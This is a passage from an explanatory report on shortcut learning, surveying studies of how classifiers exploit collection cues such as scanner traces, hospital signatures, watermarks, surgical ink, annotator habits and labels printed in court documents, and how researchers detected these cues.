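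The researchers took 46,894 normal chest X-rays, randomly split them in half, and adjusted the contrast of one half. Contrast was then the only systematic difference between the halves, so a network trained to tell them apart could learn only about contrast. They trained another network on sharpness in the same way. They then tested both networks on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital system, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same months. The networks scored close to 0.5, as they should if contrast and sharpness do not predict the disease. They scored 1.00 after the researchers artificially added the contrast or sharpness cue.

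COVIDx is a public dataset that computer scientists assembled from many sources. On it, the sharpness network separated COVID-19 images from the rest with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast network did so with an AUC of 0.81, though neither had been trained to detect COVID-19. On three datasets that medical professionals assembled, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

Zhang and colleagues also trained ordinary COVID-19 models on two of these datasets and tested them elsewhere:

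| Training data | AUC on test images from the same dataset | AUC on three outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

Anyone who compared only the first column of scores would choose the worse model. The experiment shows that contrast and sharpness alone would have been enough for a model to get most of the COVIDx model's score of 1.00. It does not show how much of that score came from them, because the sources also differed in other ways.

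File handling alone can create such differences. Ben Ahmed and colleagues found that many images in the early COVID-19 collections had lost resolution, had gone through unknown processing, or were in colour, although X-rays are greyscale. If one class passes through such steps more often than the other, the traces predict the label. Technical data in a file's header can also predict it, so Toufah and colleagues built controls for headers in mammography. Artificial images carry traces of their origin too. Zhang and colleagues' contrast network separated realistic computer-generated chest X-rays from real ones almost perfectly.

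### Chest drains

Some cues are visible and medically meaningful but appear too late to help with diagnosis. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space around the lung, and doctors may insert a tube called a chest drain to let it out. An X-ray that shows a drain therefore probably comes from a patient whose collapsed lung doctors have already found.

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues trained networks to recognise collapsed lungs in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They then built test sets of 300 images with a collapsed lung and 300 with neither a collapsed lung nor a drain. The AUC was 0.85 when every collapsed lung had a drain and 0.77 when none did. On a second public collection, the same networks scored 0.81 and 0.66. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had earlier studied that second collection and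 found an AUC of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without.

The drains may not explain the whole gap, because doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse, which is also easier to see. With an AUC of 0.77, the networks could still recognise many untreated cases. But the overall score on a mixed test set overstates how well they would do on untreated patients, who need them most. As with lactate orders for suspected sepsis, a check for temporal leakage would not catch this problem.

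### When the pooled score is higher than either part

*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer classifier trained on breast X-rays from a US university hospital and a UK research database. Its AUC was 0.945 on the combined test set, but 0.838 on the US exams alone and 0.892 on the UK exams alone. This problem isn't visible in any single image and appears only when the combined AUC is compared with the separate ones.

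AUC can be higher on a combined test set than on either of its parts, because AUC compares pairs of exams and the combined set adds pairs made up of one US exam and one UK exam. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the US screening exams and 31.4% of the UK ones, because the builders of the UK database had deliberately included many cancers. Most cancers in the combined set therefore came from the UK, and most exams without cancer came from the US. The test set's counts and the other figures that Tsue and colleagues report imply the following breakdown.

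| Cancer exam from | Cancer-free exam from | Share of all pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | US | 77% | about 0.98 |
| US | US | 13% | 0.838 |
| UK | UK | 9% | 0.892 |
| US | UK | 1% | about 0.61 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the shares, is 0.945. The model gave UK exams higher scores whether or not they showed cancer. This helped in the 77% of pairs where the UK exam showed cancer and the US exam didn't, and hurt in the 1% where the reverse was true. The pairs that raise the average have no medical use, because no clinic needs to judge whether a woman in England is more likely to have cancer than a woman in Missouri based on how two databases were built.

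Tsue and colleagues tested separately whether the images contained the cue and whether the cancer classifier used it. A network trained to identify an image's country reached an AUC of 0.954, so the cue was present. To test whether the cancer classifier depended on it, they retrained the classifier with cancers and cancer-free exams drawn equally from both countries. The gap between the two kinds of cross-country pair shrank from 0.367 to 0.092. The AUC rose to 0.861 in the US and 0.918 in the UK, but the combined AUC fell to 0.920. A developer who looked only at the combined figure would have concluded that retraining had made the model worse.

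The same effect appeared within the US hospital. Some of its exams were routine screening, and others were diagnostic, which doctors order to investigate a possible problem. Cancer was about ten times as common in the diagnostic exams. The retrained classifier scored 0.861 on screening exams and 0.862 on diagnostic ones, but 0.903 on the two together. The image probably revealed some of the doctor's suspicion, since another network could identify the type of exam from it with an AUC of 0.798.

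Even the labels printed on the film helped predict the diagnosis. Technologists often mark an image to show which breast it is and from what angle. Tsue and colleagues trained a model on images from which they had erased the breast, leaving only these markers. It predicted cancer in the US exams with an AUC of 0.691, because images without a marker were about twice as likely to show cancer. The researchers had removed the markers before training the classifier that scored 0.945, so the markers did not contribute to that score.

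Combining datasets can also lower the AUC if the model gives higher scores to the source with less cancer. Tsue and colleagues recommend reporting results for each source separately or making the disease equally common in all of them.

### Hospital signatures in pretrained pathology models

All the models so far learned from labelled images, so Bayes' rule explains why they would learn to use a cue. Newer medical systems often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of images without labels. It converts any image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A hospital or company then trains a small classifier on the embeddings for a particular diagnosis. The foundation model's training includes no diagnosis for a cue to predict, but it is designed to capture whatever patterns recur in the images, including those left by each laboratory's way of cutting, staining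 and scanning tissue.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on small patches of tissue from five types of cancer and five medical centres. From the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the type of cancer with 83%.

They also examined the errors of a classifier that assigns each patch the most common cancer type among the patches with the most similar embeddings. For each error, they checked which patches had caused it. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of these would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. This is evidence that the classifier relied on the centre, confusing two cancers because the same laboratory had prepared the samples.

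Larger studies have reached similar results. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) found robustness deficits in all 20 models they tested, on tissue from 34 centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, the hospital could be identified from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the training data had linked its hospital to healthy tissue. More training data seems to help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), citing an earlier version of the study, reports a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness.

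Nearly every model encodes the hospital, so the useful comparison is how strongly the hospital competes with the biology. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, measure this for each image as

margin = (h − b) / (h + b)

Here b is the average distance from the image's embedding to the five nearest embeddings of the same tissue type from other hospitals, and h is the average distance to the five nearest embeddings of a different tissue type from the same hospital. A positive margin means that sharing a tissue type brings embeddings closer together than sharing a hospital does.

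Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology models on lymph-node tissue with and without breast cancer, and could identify the hospital from each model with at least 91% accuracy. A model trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as the lowest of them, so the hospital's signature is easy to detect even without training in pathology. The margin by which biology outweighed the hospital varied widely, with a median of +0.20 for Virchow2 and −0.44 for Hibou-L. Yet the two models were similar in how accurately the hospital could be identified (96% for Virchow2 and 100% for Hibou-L), and both distinguished cancer from normal tissue with at least 97% accuracy. Even for Virchow2, the hospital outweighed or equalled the biology in 13% of images.

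To test whether the margin predicts harm, the researchers trained diagnostic classifiers on data in which they gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones. Among four models that analyse whole slides of prostate tissue, the average loss at hospitals in the training data ranged from 6.5% to 24.5% of the accuracy above chance. Because the researchers created the link, these figures measure how vulnerable the models are to it. The harm in a real hospital would depend on how strongly hospital and diagnosis were linked in the training data used there.

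A model does not seem to need a strong hospital signature to be accurate. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compared seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models performed well despite these changes, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) further trained ten models to make them less sensitive to stain and scanner, and the models' average performance on other pathology tasks also improved.

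Their study also suggests that much of a "hospital signature" may come from the hospital's equipment. Before the extra training, Phikon-v2's embeddings of tissue from five Dutch centres formed groups unrelated to cancer. Three centres that used the same type of scanner fell into one group, and the other two, each with a different scanner, formed their own. If equipment is the source, a hospital that replaces its scanner could produce images unlike those used to train a model on its own patients.

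For radiology, the evidence is less direct. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network trained to identify which of four large public collections a chest X-ray came from did so almost perfectly. The images therefore contain cues to their source, but this network was trained specifically to find them. Its success does not show that a large pretrained radiology model encodes the source as strongly, or that a diagnosis built on such a model would depend on it.

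## What do image classifiers learn from photographers' choices?

Most photographers, unlike X-ray technicians, don't follow a protocol. They choose the subject, angle, distance, background and moment, use whatever camera they own, and decide which pictures to publish. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) uses the term "capture bias" for the effects of the camera and of the collector's preferred viewpoints and lighting. Decisions about what to photograph and publish add selection bias.

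A photographer's choice can predict a label if photographers make it differently for different subjects. People photograph birds from a distance with long lenses, which blur the background, so a classifier can learn to treat a blurred background as evidence of a bird. Sellers tend to photograph products on plain white backgrounds. Chairs usually stand upright in a room that suits them, because few people post a picture of a chair lying on its side in a bathroom. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) point out in *ObjectNet* that large datasets come mainly from pictures people wanted to share online, which leaves out many ordinary backgrounds, angles and lighting conditions.

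In a well-known but undocumented machine learning anecdote, an army trains a neural network to find tanks among trees. The network does very well on held-out photographs but fails on new ones. Someone then notices that the photographers took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others in sunshine, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Versions disagree about whose army it was, when it happened and whether the tanks came with clouds or sun, and nobody seems to have traced the story to a published experiment.

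### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, devised a test called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 collections used in object recognition and trained a simple classifier to identify the collection a new picture came from. The classifier did far better than chance, even though the makers of most of these collections had aimed for as much variety as possible, which should have made the task very hard. It succeeded partly because some collections favoured city streets and others single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from the pictures in five collections, and the classifier could still tell the collections apart. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the car in LabelMe.

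Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with modern networks and much larger collections. They took a million training pictures each from YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and from CC and DataComp, which contain captioned images from across the web. Twenty machine-learning researchers tried the same task, with unlimited time to browse the training pictures. As a control, Liu and He randomly divided one collection into three parts and trained a network to tell the parts apart. The network could memorise the training pictures if there were few enough, but it did no better than chance on new ones.

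In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) ran the test on 100,000 chest X-rays from each of four public collections. They made sure no patient had images in both the training and test sets, converted all the images to the same file format and size, and cropped them to the lungs. They also put black patches over the top corners, where letters and other marks often appear.

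| Test | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Torralba and Efros, 12 collections | 39% | 8% |
| Torralba and Efros, cars from 5 collections | 61% | 20% |
| Liu and He, 3 web collections | 84.7% | 33% |
| Liu and He, the same task done by people | 45.4% | 33% |
| Liu and He, random parts of one collection | about 33% | 33% |
| Dack and Dai, 4 chest X-ray collections | 99.3% | 25% |

High accuracy at telling image collections apart shows that they differ in some way that also holds for new pictures. It doesn't identify the difference or show that a classifier trained to recognise horses or pneumonia would use it, and the same is true of scanner traces.

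To test whether the differences matter in practice, Torralba and Efros trained classifiers on one collection to find pictures containing cars, then tested them on five others. Average precision fell from 53.4% on the collection used for training to 27.5% on the others. Photographers' habits can't explain all of this drop, because the collections also differed in what was labeled a car and in how difficult they were. Classifiers trained to find people in PASCAL VOC or ImageNet scored higher, on average, on the other collections than on their own, because some of the others were much easier.

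### Subject matter or image size?

Liu and He believed that their networks relied largely on what the pictures showed. Heavily blurring the pictures or shrinking them to 32 × 32 pixels should destroy most of the faint traces of file processing, but accuracy was still 78.1% after blurring and 68.4% after shrinking. The networks had also learned something useful for recognising objects. A simple classifier built on their internal representations identified 27.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights.

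Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, disagree. They noticed that the three collections contain pictures of different sizes, and that resizing them all to one size leaves traces that depend on the original size. To test this, they generated meaningless textures and gave them to three networks trained to name the dataset a picture came from. When the textures were 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 pixels, a common size in CC, they assigned about half to CC. Shrinking every picture to 112 pixels and enlarging it again before training lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 70%.

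The textures show convincingly that the networks respond to original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou also argue that the collections barely differ in content. They sorted the pictures into three groups by content, without using the dataset labels, and the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time. But this method finds the largest divisions among the pictures, such as people versus buildings. Suppose 60% of one collection and 30% of another show people. A classifier can use that difference to guess the source, even though the group of pictures showing people would contain many from both collections. The shrinking experiment doesn't settle the question either, because it removed real detail and, as Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge, left some of the resizing traces in place.

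The X-ray result has more than one explanation too. When Dack and Dai shuffled the pixels in each image, which destroys the anatomy and leaves only the mix of brightness levels, accuracy was still 62.5%. They conclude that brightness and texture matter far more than anatomical structure. However, a network given only outlines of the organs reached 88.6%, so shape or framing must also reveal the source. For example, the left lung filled 16.8% of the average PadChest image, compared with 12% to 14% in the other three collections.

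### Traces of cameras and compression

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for similar traces in 47 general-purpose networks that convert pictures into embeddings. They compressed each ImageNet picture to one of six levels using JPEG, a file format that discards fine detail to save space. A simple classifier identified the level from the most sensitive networks' embeddings with over 80% accuracy, although people often can't see the difference between levels.

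The embeddings also contained information about the camera. Ramos and colleagues covered 95% of each photograph to limit clues from its subject, then tried to identify which of nine manufacturers had made the camera. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Using networks trained on captioned pictures, such as OpenAI's CLIP, the researchers were right more than 20% of the time, and in some cases more than 30%.

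These traces can affect which pictures a network treats as similar. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, then used the embeddings to search for the matching photograph of each one. With one network, the search almost always succeeded when the wrong candidates came from a different type of camera than the query, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type. The network sometimes rated a different scene taken with the same type of camera as more similar than the same scene taken with the other type.

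Networks trained on captioned pictures were the most sensitive, and self-supervised networks, whose training includes heavily altered copies of each picture, were the least. When Ramos and colleagues added such alterations to the training of a caption-based network, its embeddings contained less information about processing and cameras.

Some detectors of AI-made images are built on caption-based networks. Ramos and colleagues presume that these detectors work because of the same sensitivity, though they didn't test this. If they are right, the detectors' training data matters. When the real photographs are JPEG files and the generated ones have never been compressed, a detector can separate them by compression alone, and it may then miss a generated picture that someone has saved as a JPEG. Ramos and colleagues cite a study of generated-image datasets by Grommelt and colleagues, which found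 that differences in JPEG compression can make evaluations misleading.

### A copyright tag on horse pictures

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years in an object recognition competition. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined a classifier that did well on it using Fisher vectors, an older technique than deep learning. They traced its predictions back to individual pixels and found that for some horse pictures the most important pixels were in the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the photographs were collected automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures often carried a copyright watermark, and that neither the organisers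 nor the competitors noticed this for many years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier could no longer recognise the horse. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". The tag can't account for most of its success with horses, since four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. For those, it relied on the horse and rider, or on the wooden hurdles in pictures of show jumping. The hurdles are also a product of photographers' choices, but they are related to horses.

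A deep network trained on the same photographs gave almost the same answers with the tag removed. Other deep networks may still rely on it. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that VGG16, another deep network, gave the watermark high relevance in a horse picture, but this evidence is a map of important pixels, which is weaker than editing the picture and checking whether the output changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues' own deep network had a different shortcut. Their software added a border to make each picture square, and in aeroplane pictures the border was usually plain blue, like the sky. The network used the border to recognise aeroplanes, and its output changed considerably when they filled the border differently.

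### Ink on skin

Doctors may mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink before removing it. If they photograph the mole afterwards, the ink reflects their suspicion in the same way as an order for a blood test. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether ink affected a melanoma classifier that was already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, before and after marking them with ink. Each mole's two photographs form a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that differ in one suspected cue and are otherwise the same. The researchers also cropped the pictures to remove the ink. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

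| Photographs | Melanomas found (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 harmless moles) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to remove ink | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink reduced specificity, the share of harmless moles that the classifier correctly cleared, from 84.1% to 45.8%. The AUC fell much less, because the scores of harmless moles rose without overtaking those of most melanomas. A clinic using the classifier's usual threshold would still have had more than three times as many false alarms. Cropping raised specificity to 97.2%, well above the 84.1% for unmarked photographs, so it must have done more than remove the ink. It may have removed other distractions or given the classifier a closer view of the mole. The researchers suggest that melanomas in the training data carried ink more often than harmless moles did, which would explain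 the effect, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Photographs without the usual habits

Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet, a test set of 50,000 photographs, to test how well classifiers perform when photographers can't follow their habits. They paid online workers to photograph household objects at home. For each picture, they randomly assigned the worker one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations.

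Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, using the 113 kinds of object that appear in both ImageNet and ObjectNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. One of them, ResNet-152, recognised only 29% of the objects, while seven people scored about 95% in a preliminary test. All six networks date from 2012 to 2018, so these results don't show how current vision models would do.

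Unfamiliar cameras or lighting probably weren't the main problem. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet pictures of each object raised accuracy by 10 points, to 39%. The same amount of retraining had added about 37 points on average across 11 other datasets. Even 64 pictures of each object raised ObjectNet accuracy only to 50%. But some of the difficulty may not come from collection cues, since an odd angle can make an object harder to recognise even for someone with no expectations about how people photograph it.

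It is also hard to say how much each factor contributed. Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms, rotations and angles from best to worst for each object and averaged the results across objects. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for angles. This method exaggerates the gaps because some rooms, rotations and angles will score higher than others by chance. With about 40 pictures of each object in each room, chance alone would produce a gap of around ten points or more between the best and worst rooms.

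The workers still made some choices of their own under random instructions. For example, they held some kinds of object in their hands more often than others. Many workers who didn't own an object photographed a picture of it on a screen. The researchers removed these photographs, which made up 23% of the total, partly because classifiers recognize objects in them very easily.

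## What do text classifiers learn from annotators' habits?

People who write examples for a dataset have habits, and a model can learn them. The best-studied case is natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), can't be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral.

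*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of more than 550,000 sentence pairs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo. Each worker had to write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MultiNLI, a later dataset of over 400,000 pairs, used the same method with text from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources instead of photo captions.

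Workers therefore knew the label before they wrote each sentence, so any shortcut they used for one kind of sentence became evidence of its label. An easy way to contradict a caption is to negate it or to write that the person in it is asleep. An easy way to write something certainly true is to use vaguer words, such as "animals" for "dogs" or "some" for an exact number. For a neutral sentence, a worker can add a reason or purpose that the caption doesn't mention.

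### Finding the label without the premise

Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise should depend on the premise. To test this, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for guessing the most common label.

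Some words in SNLI hypotheses strongly predicted the label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) calculated how often hypotheses containing each word had a given label. In its count, all 52 SNLI hypotheses with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping", while 93% of the 44 with "tall" were neutral. Stanford NLP's *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited* introduces the dataset with a randomly chosen pair whose hypothesis is "The man is sleeping" and whose label is contradiction. Researchers found these words by counting, but a language model can now propose candidate patterns automatically, as in *UNMASK* (2026).

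The words that best predict a label are fairly rare, so the classifier must have combined many small clues, including length. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Workers also seem to have written some entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailments used only words found there, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

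None of this makes the labels wrong. "There are animals outdoors" follows from the sentence about dogs, and a model that understands English should know that a dog is an animal. But "animals" appears much more often in entailments than in the other two classes, so a model can score well without checking whether the premise mentions a dog.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full models, which read both sentences, also used these cues. They split the test sets into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On one of the MultiNLI test sets, the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. The hard examples may be harder for other reasons too, such as ambiguous wording, so the gap doesn't measure reliance on the cues exactly. But the model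 was also using the premise, since it labelled 72.7% of the hard SNLI examples correctly and the hypothesis-only classifier had got all of them wrong.

### Writing examples and judging them

Not every dataset asks workers to write. Sometimes researchers pair up existing or automatically generated sentences, and workers only choose the label. A worker's habits can then affect the label but not the wording. Poliak and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only neural network on ten datasets built in different ways:

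| Dataset | How people or software made the examples | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Always guessing the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote hypotheses | 69% | 34% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote hypotheses | 56% | 35% |
| SciTail | Workers judged pairs | 67% | 60% |
| JOCI | Workers judged pairs | 63% | 57% |
| ADD-1 | Workers judged pairs | 85% | 85% |
| SICK | Workers judged pairs | 57% | 57% |
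| MPE | Workers judged pairs | 42% | 42% |
| SPR | Software converted older data | 87% | 65% |
| FN+ | Software converted older data | 61% | 57% |
| DPR | Software converted older data | 50% | 50% |

The network beat guessing on six datasets, and relative to the score for guessing, it gained most on the two where workers wrote the hypotheses. This is limited evidence that judging is safer than writing, and Poliak and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. The four datasets where the network gained nothing are also the four smallest, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, so it may have had too few examples to learn from. The word counts are better evidence. In MPE, where workers only judged, no common word was nearly as strongly associated with a label as "Nobody" or "sleeping" was in SNLI.

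A high hypothesis-only score can also have sources other than annotators' habits. Many SPR hypotheses state that someone or something was sentient in an event, and the network correctly accepted this of "experts" and rejected it of "the campaign". It was using knowledge about the world, although the task was meant to test reasoning from a premise. In FN+, software had replaced single words in a sentence, and the replacements that changed the meaning often broke the grammar too. In the samples of the network's answers that Poliak and colleagues read, 88% of the correctly labelled entailments were grammatical, compared with 20% of the correctly labelled non-entailments.

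Judging habits are harder to detect this way, because they may depend on both sentences. Stanford NLP's page for the dataset, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, shows some pairs with verdicts from five workers. One pair has the premise "An older and younger man smiling" and a hypothesis in which two men are smiling and laughing at cats playing on the floor. Four workers chose neutral and one chose entailment. If that worker routinely accepts plausible extra details, a model trained on many of their verdicts learns to accept them too, even if the wording of the hypotheses gives no clue to the verdict.

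### Individual habits and shared instructions

Geva, Goldberg and Berant asked how much of what a model learns is specific to individual writers in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019). They used MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA (science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). A few people had written much of the multiple-choice data, including one who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. The model was BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapted to each task with further training.

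The researchers first added a code to every example identifying the annotator who wrote it. They then used a collector-disjoint split, in which no annotator appears in both the training and the test data. For each dataset, they held out five different groups of five annotators and compared accuracy with that on a random split of the same size.

| Dataset | Accuracy without writer's identity | Accuracy with writer's identity | Change for unfamiliar writers, in points |
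|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23 to −12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | −10 to +7 |
| MultiNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | −5 to +3 |

The improvement on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the other two improvements were statistically significant. In MultiNLI, each worker wrote one sentence for each label, so a worker's identity alone can reveal very little about the label. It probably helps because the model can use it to interpret that worker's wording. For example, the same adjective might be a stronger sign of a neutral sentence from one worker than from another.

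A model can often recognise the writer from the text without being given the writer's code. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to pick out the five most productive writers in each dataset and scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed examples and false matches. The scores were 0.76 to 0.91 for CommonsenseQA, and 0.8 for the person who wrote a quarter of OpenBookQA. On MultiNLI, which had 380 writers, they were below 0.5.

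The large drops on OpenBookQA come from small test sets of roughly 45 to 130 questions each, but accuracy fell for all five groups. The drops could also have occurred because these people wrote harder questions. Geva and colleagues tested this on the most productive writers by moving 10% to 30% of one person's examples into the training data and removing the same number of other examples. If the questions were just harder, this should make little difference, but accuracy on the person's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. The model had therefore been missing something specific to each writer, though this could include favourite topics as well as phrasing. On MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that its writers differed mostly in how difficult their examples were.

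MultiNLI's hypotheses contain strong cues to the label, but individual writers have only weak effects, probably because the workers share their habits. Testing a model on workers who wrote none of its training examples can't reveal a shared habit, because those workers also negate a sentence when they need a contradiction.

The instructions are one source of shared habits. In SNLI's example about dogs, the entailed sentence drops the number and replaces "dogs" with "animals" and the field with "outdoors", while the neutral sentence adds a purpose ("to catch a stick"). "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly linked to entailment in SNLI, and purpose clauses are typical of its neutral sentences. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving other workers a different example, and personal photos often show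 dogs and outdoor scenes, which could also explain the two words.

Instructions also affect how workers judge sentences. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier, 2017) describes MPE, a dataset in which each premise is four captions of one photo. Its instructions told workers that, given what they know from the captions, it is "probably safe to assume the extra information is true". Under that rule, a worker could accept the sentence about puppies chasing a stick, which SNLI's instructions give as an example of neutral. A model trained on either dataset learns the convention chosen by that dataset's designers, and hiring new workers under the same instructions would not reveal this.

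### Answers printed in court documents

Court registries, which are public databases of court decisions, provide labels without crowd workers. They list details such as the type of court and the form of the ruling with each decision. A researcher can hide one of these details and ask a model to predict it from the text, but the text may contain the answer. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) checked for this problem in tasks built from the registries of France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania.

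Ovcharov's check was a keyword scan that used no model. It searched the first 1,500 characters of each document for the name of each possible label, returned the longest match, and guessed the most common label if it found none. All 1,000 Lithuanian documents came with a header, added by the court system's web portal, that stated the type of case and its subject. The scan identified the type of case correctly for 75% of documents with the header left in and 49% with it removed, while guessing would score 25%.

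The header is a collection cue in the strict sense, and deleting it removes the cue. Other answers are part of the documents themselves. A decision of France's Cour de cassation, for instance, opens with the court's name, which can't be removed without altering the document. To see whether models depended on such names, Ovcharov replaced them with a blank marker in the six tasks where the scan beat guessing, then tested nine language models on the original and edited versions.

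| Task | Guessing | Keyword scan | Median change in models' accuracy after masking, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, ruling or advisory opinion | 50% | 96% | −15.6 |
| French, type of court | 33% | 84% | −1.1 |
| Polish, form of decision | 33% | 66% | −8.3 |
| Czech, form of decision | 50% | 56% | −15.5 |
| Lithuanian, type of case | 25% | 49% | −14.8 |
| French, form of decision | 21% | 45% | −13.9 |

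The scan's success on a task doesn't predict how much a model relies on the printed answer. On the French court task, the scan did very well, but most models scored almost as well without the names, so they had other ways to recognise the court. The loss also varied by model. On the Dutch task, Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, barely better than guessing, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 100% to 99.9%. Sonnet 5 stayed within one point of its original score on five of the six tasks and lost 4.2 points on the other. For a few models, part of the loss came from formatting, because they answered with a paragraph when the name was missing.

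Doing well without the names doesn't prove that a model understands the law either. The same office issues every Dutch advisory opinion in the dataset, and masking left its name in the documents. Ovcharov concludes that the successful models still use that name to tell opinions from rulings.

Registries can also introduce labelling habits. In the French task on the form of a decision, the registry labelled 165 documents "other", although most were ordinary judgments in substance. No model matched the registry's label on more than 2.4% of them. A classifier trained on the registry's labels could probably do better, because the category is concentrated in particular courts, but it would be learning how documents are filed rather than anything about law.

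*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a similar leak in two datasets for predicting which laws apply to a case. Some case descriptions named the articles the model was supposed to predict, which would not happen with a case that no court has discussed yet. The researchers found these by inspecting a few random cases, so they don't know how common the problem is. In response, they masked every number in the text.

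### Facts that a language model invented

Researchers now use language models to remove the outcome from court documents, but this can create a new cue. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of US court cases in which a model has to predict the outcome from the facts alone. They used a language model to extract those facts from written opinions, and in the first version the extracted "facts" included verdicts and awards of money.

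The researchers revised the extraction prompt over six rounds. They also asked a language model to name the winner from each set of facts, and kept revising until this check found no real leaks. A simple word-based classifier then found more leaks, because some stock phrases were linked to the outcome in a way that showed only across many cases. After fixing those, they read 60 cases by hand, 20 from each of three groups. In one group, 5 of the 20 sets of facts were invented.

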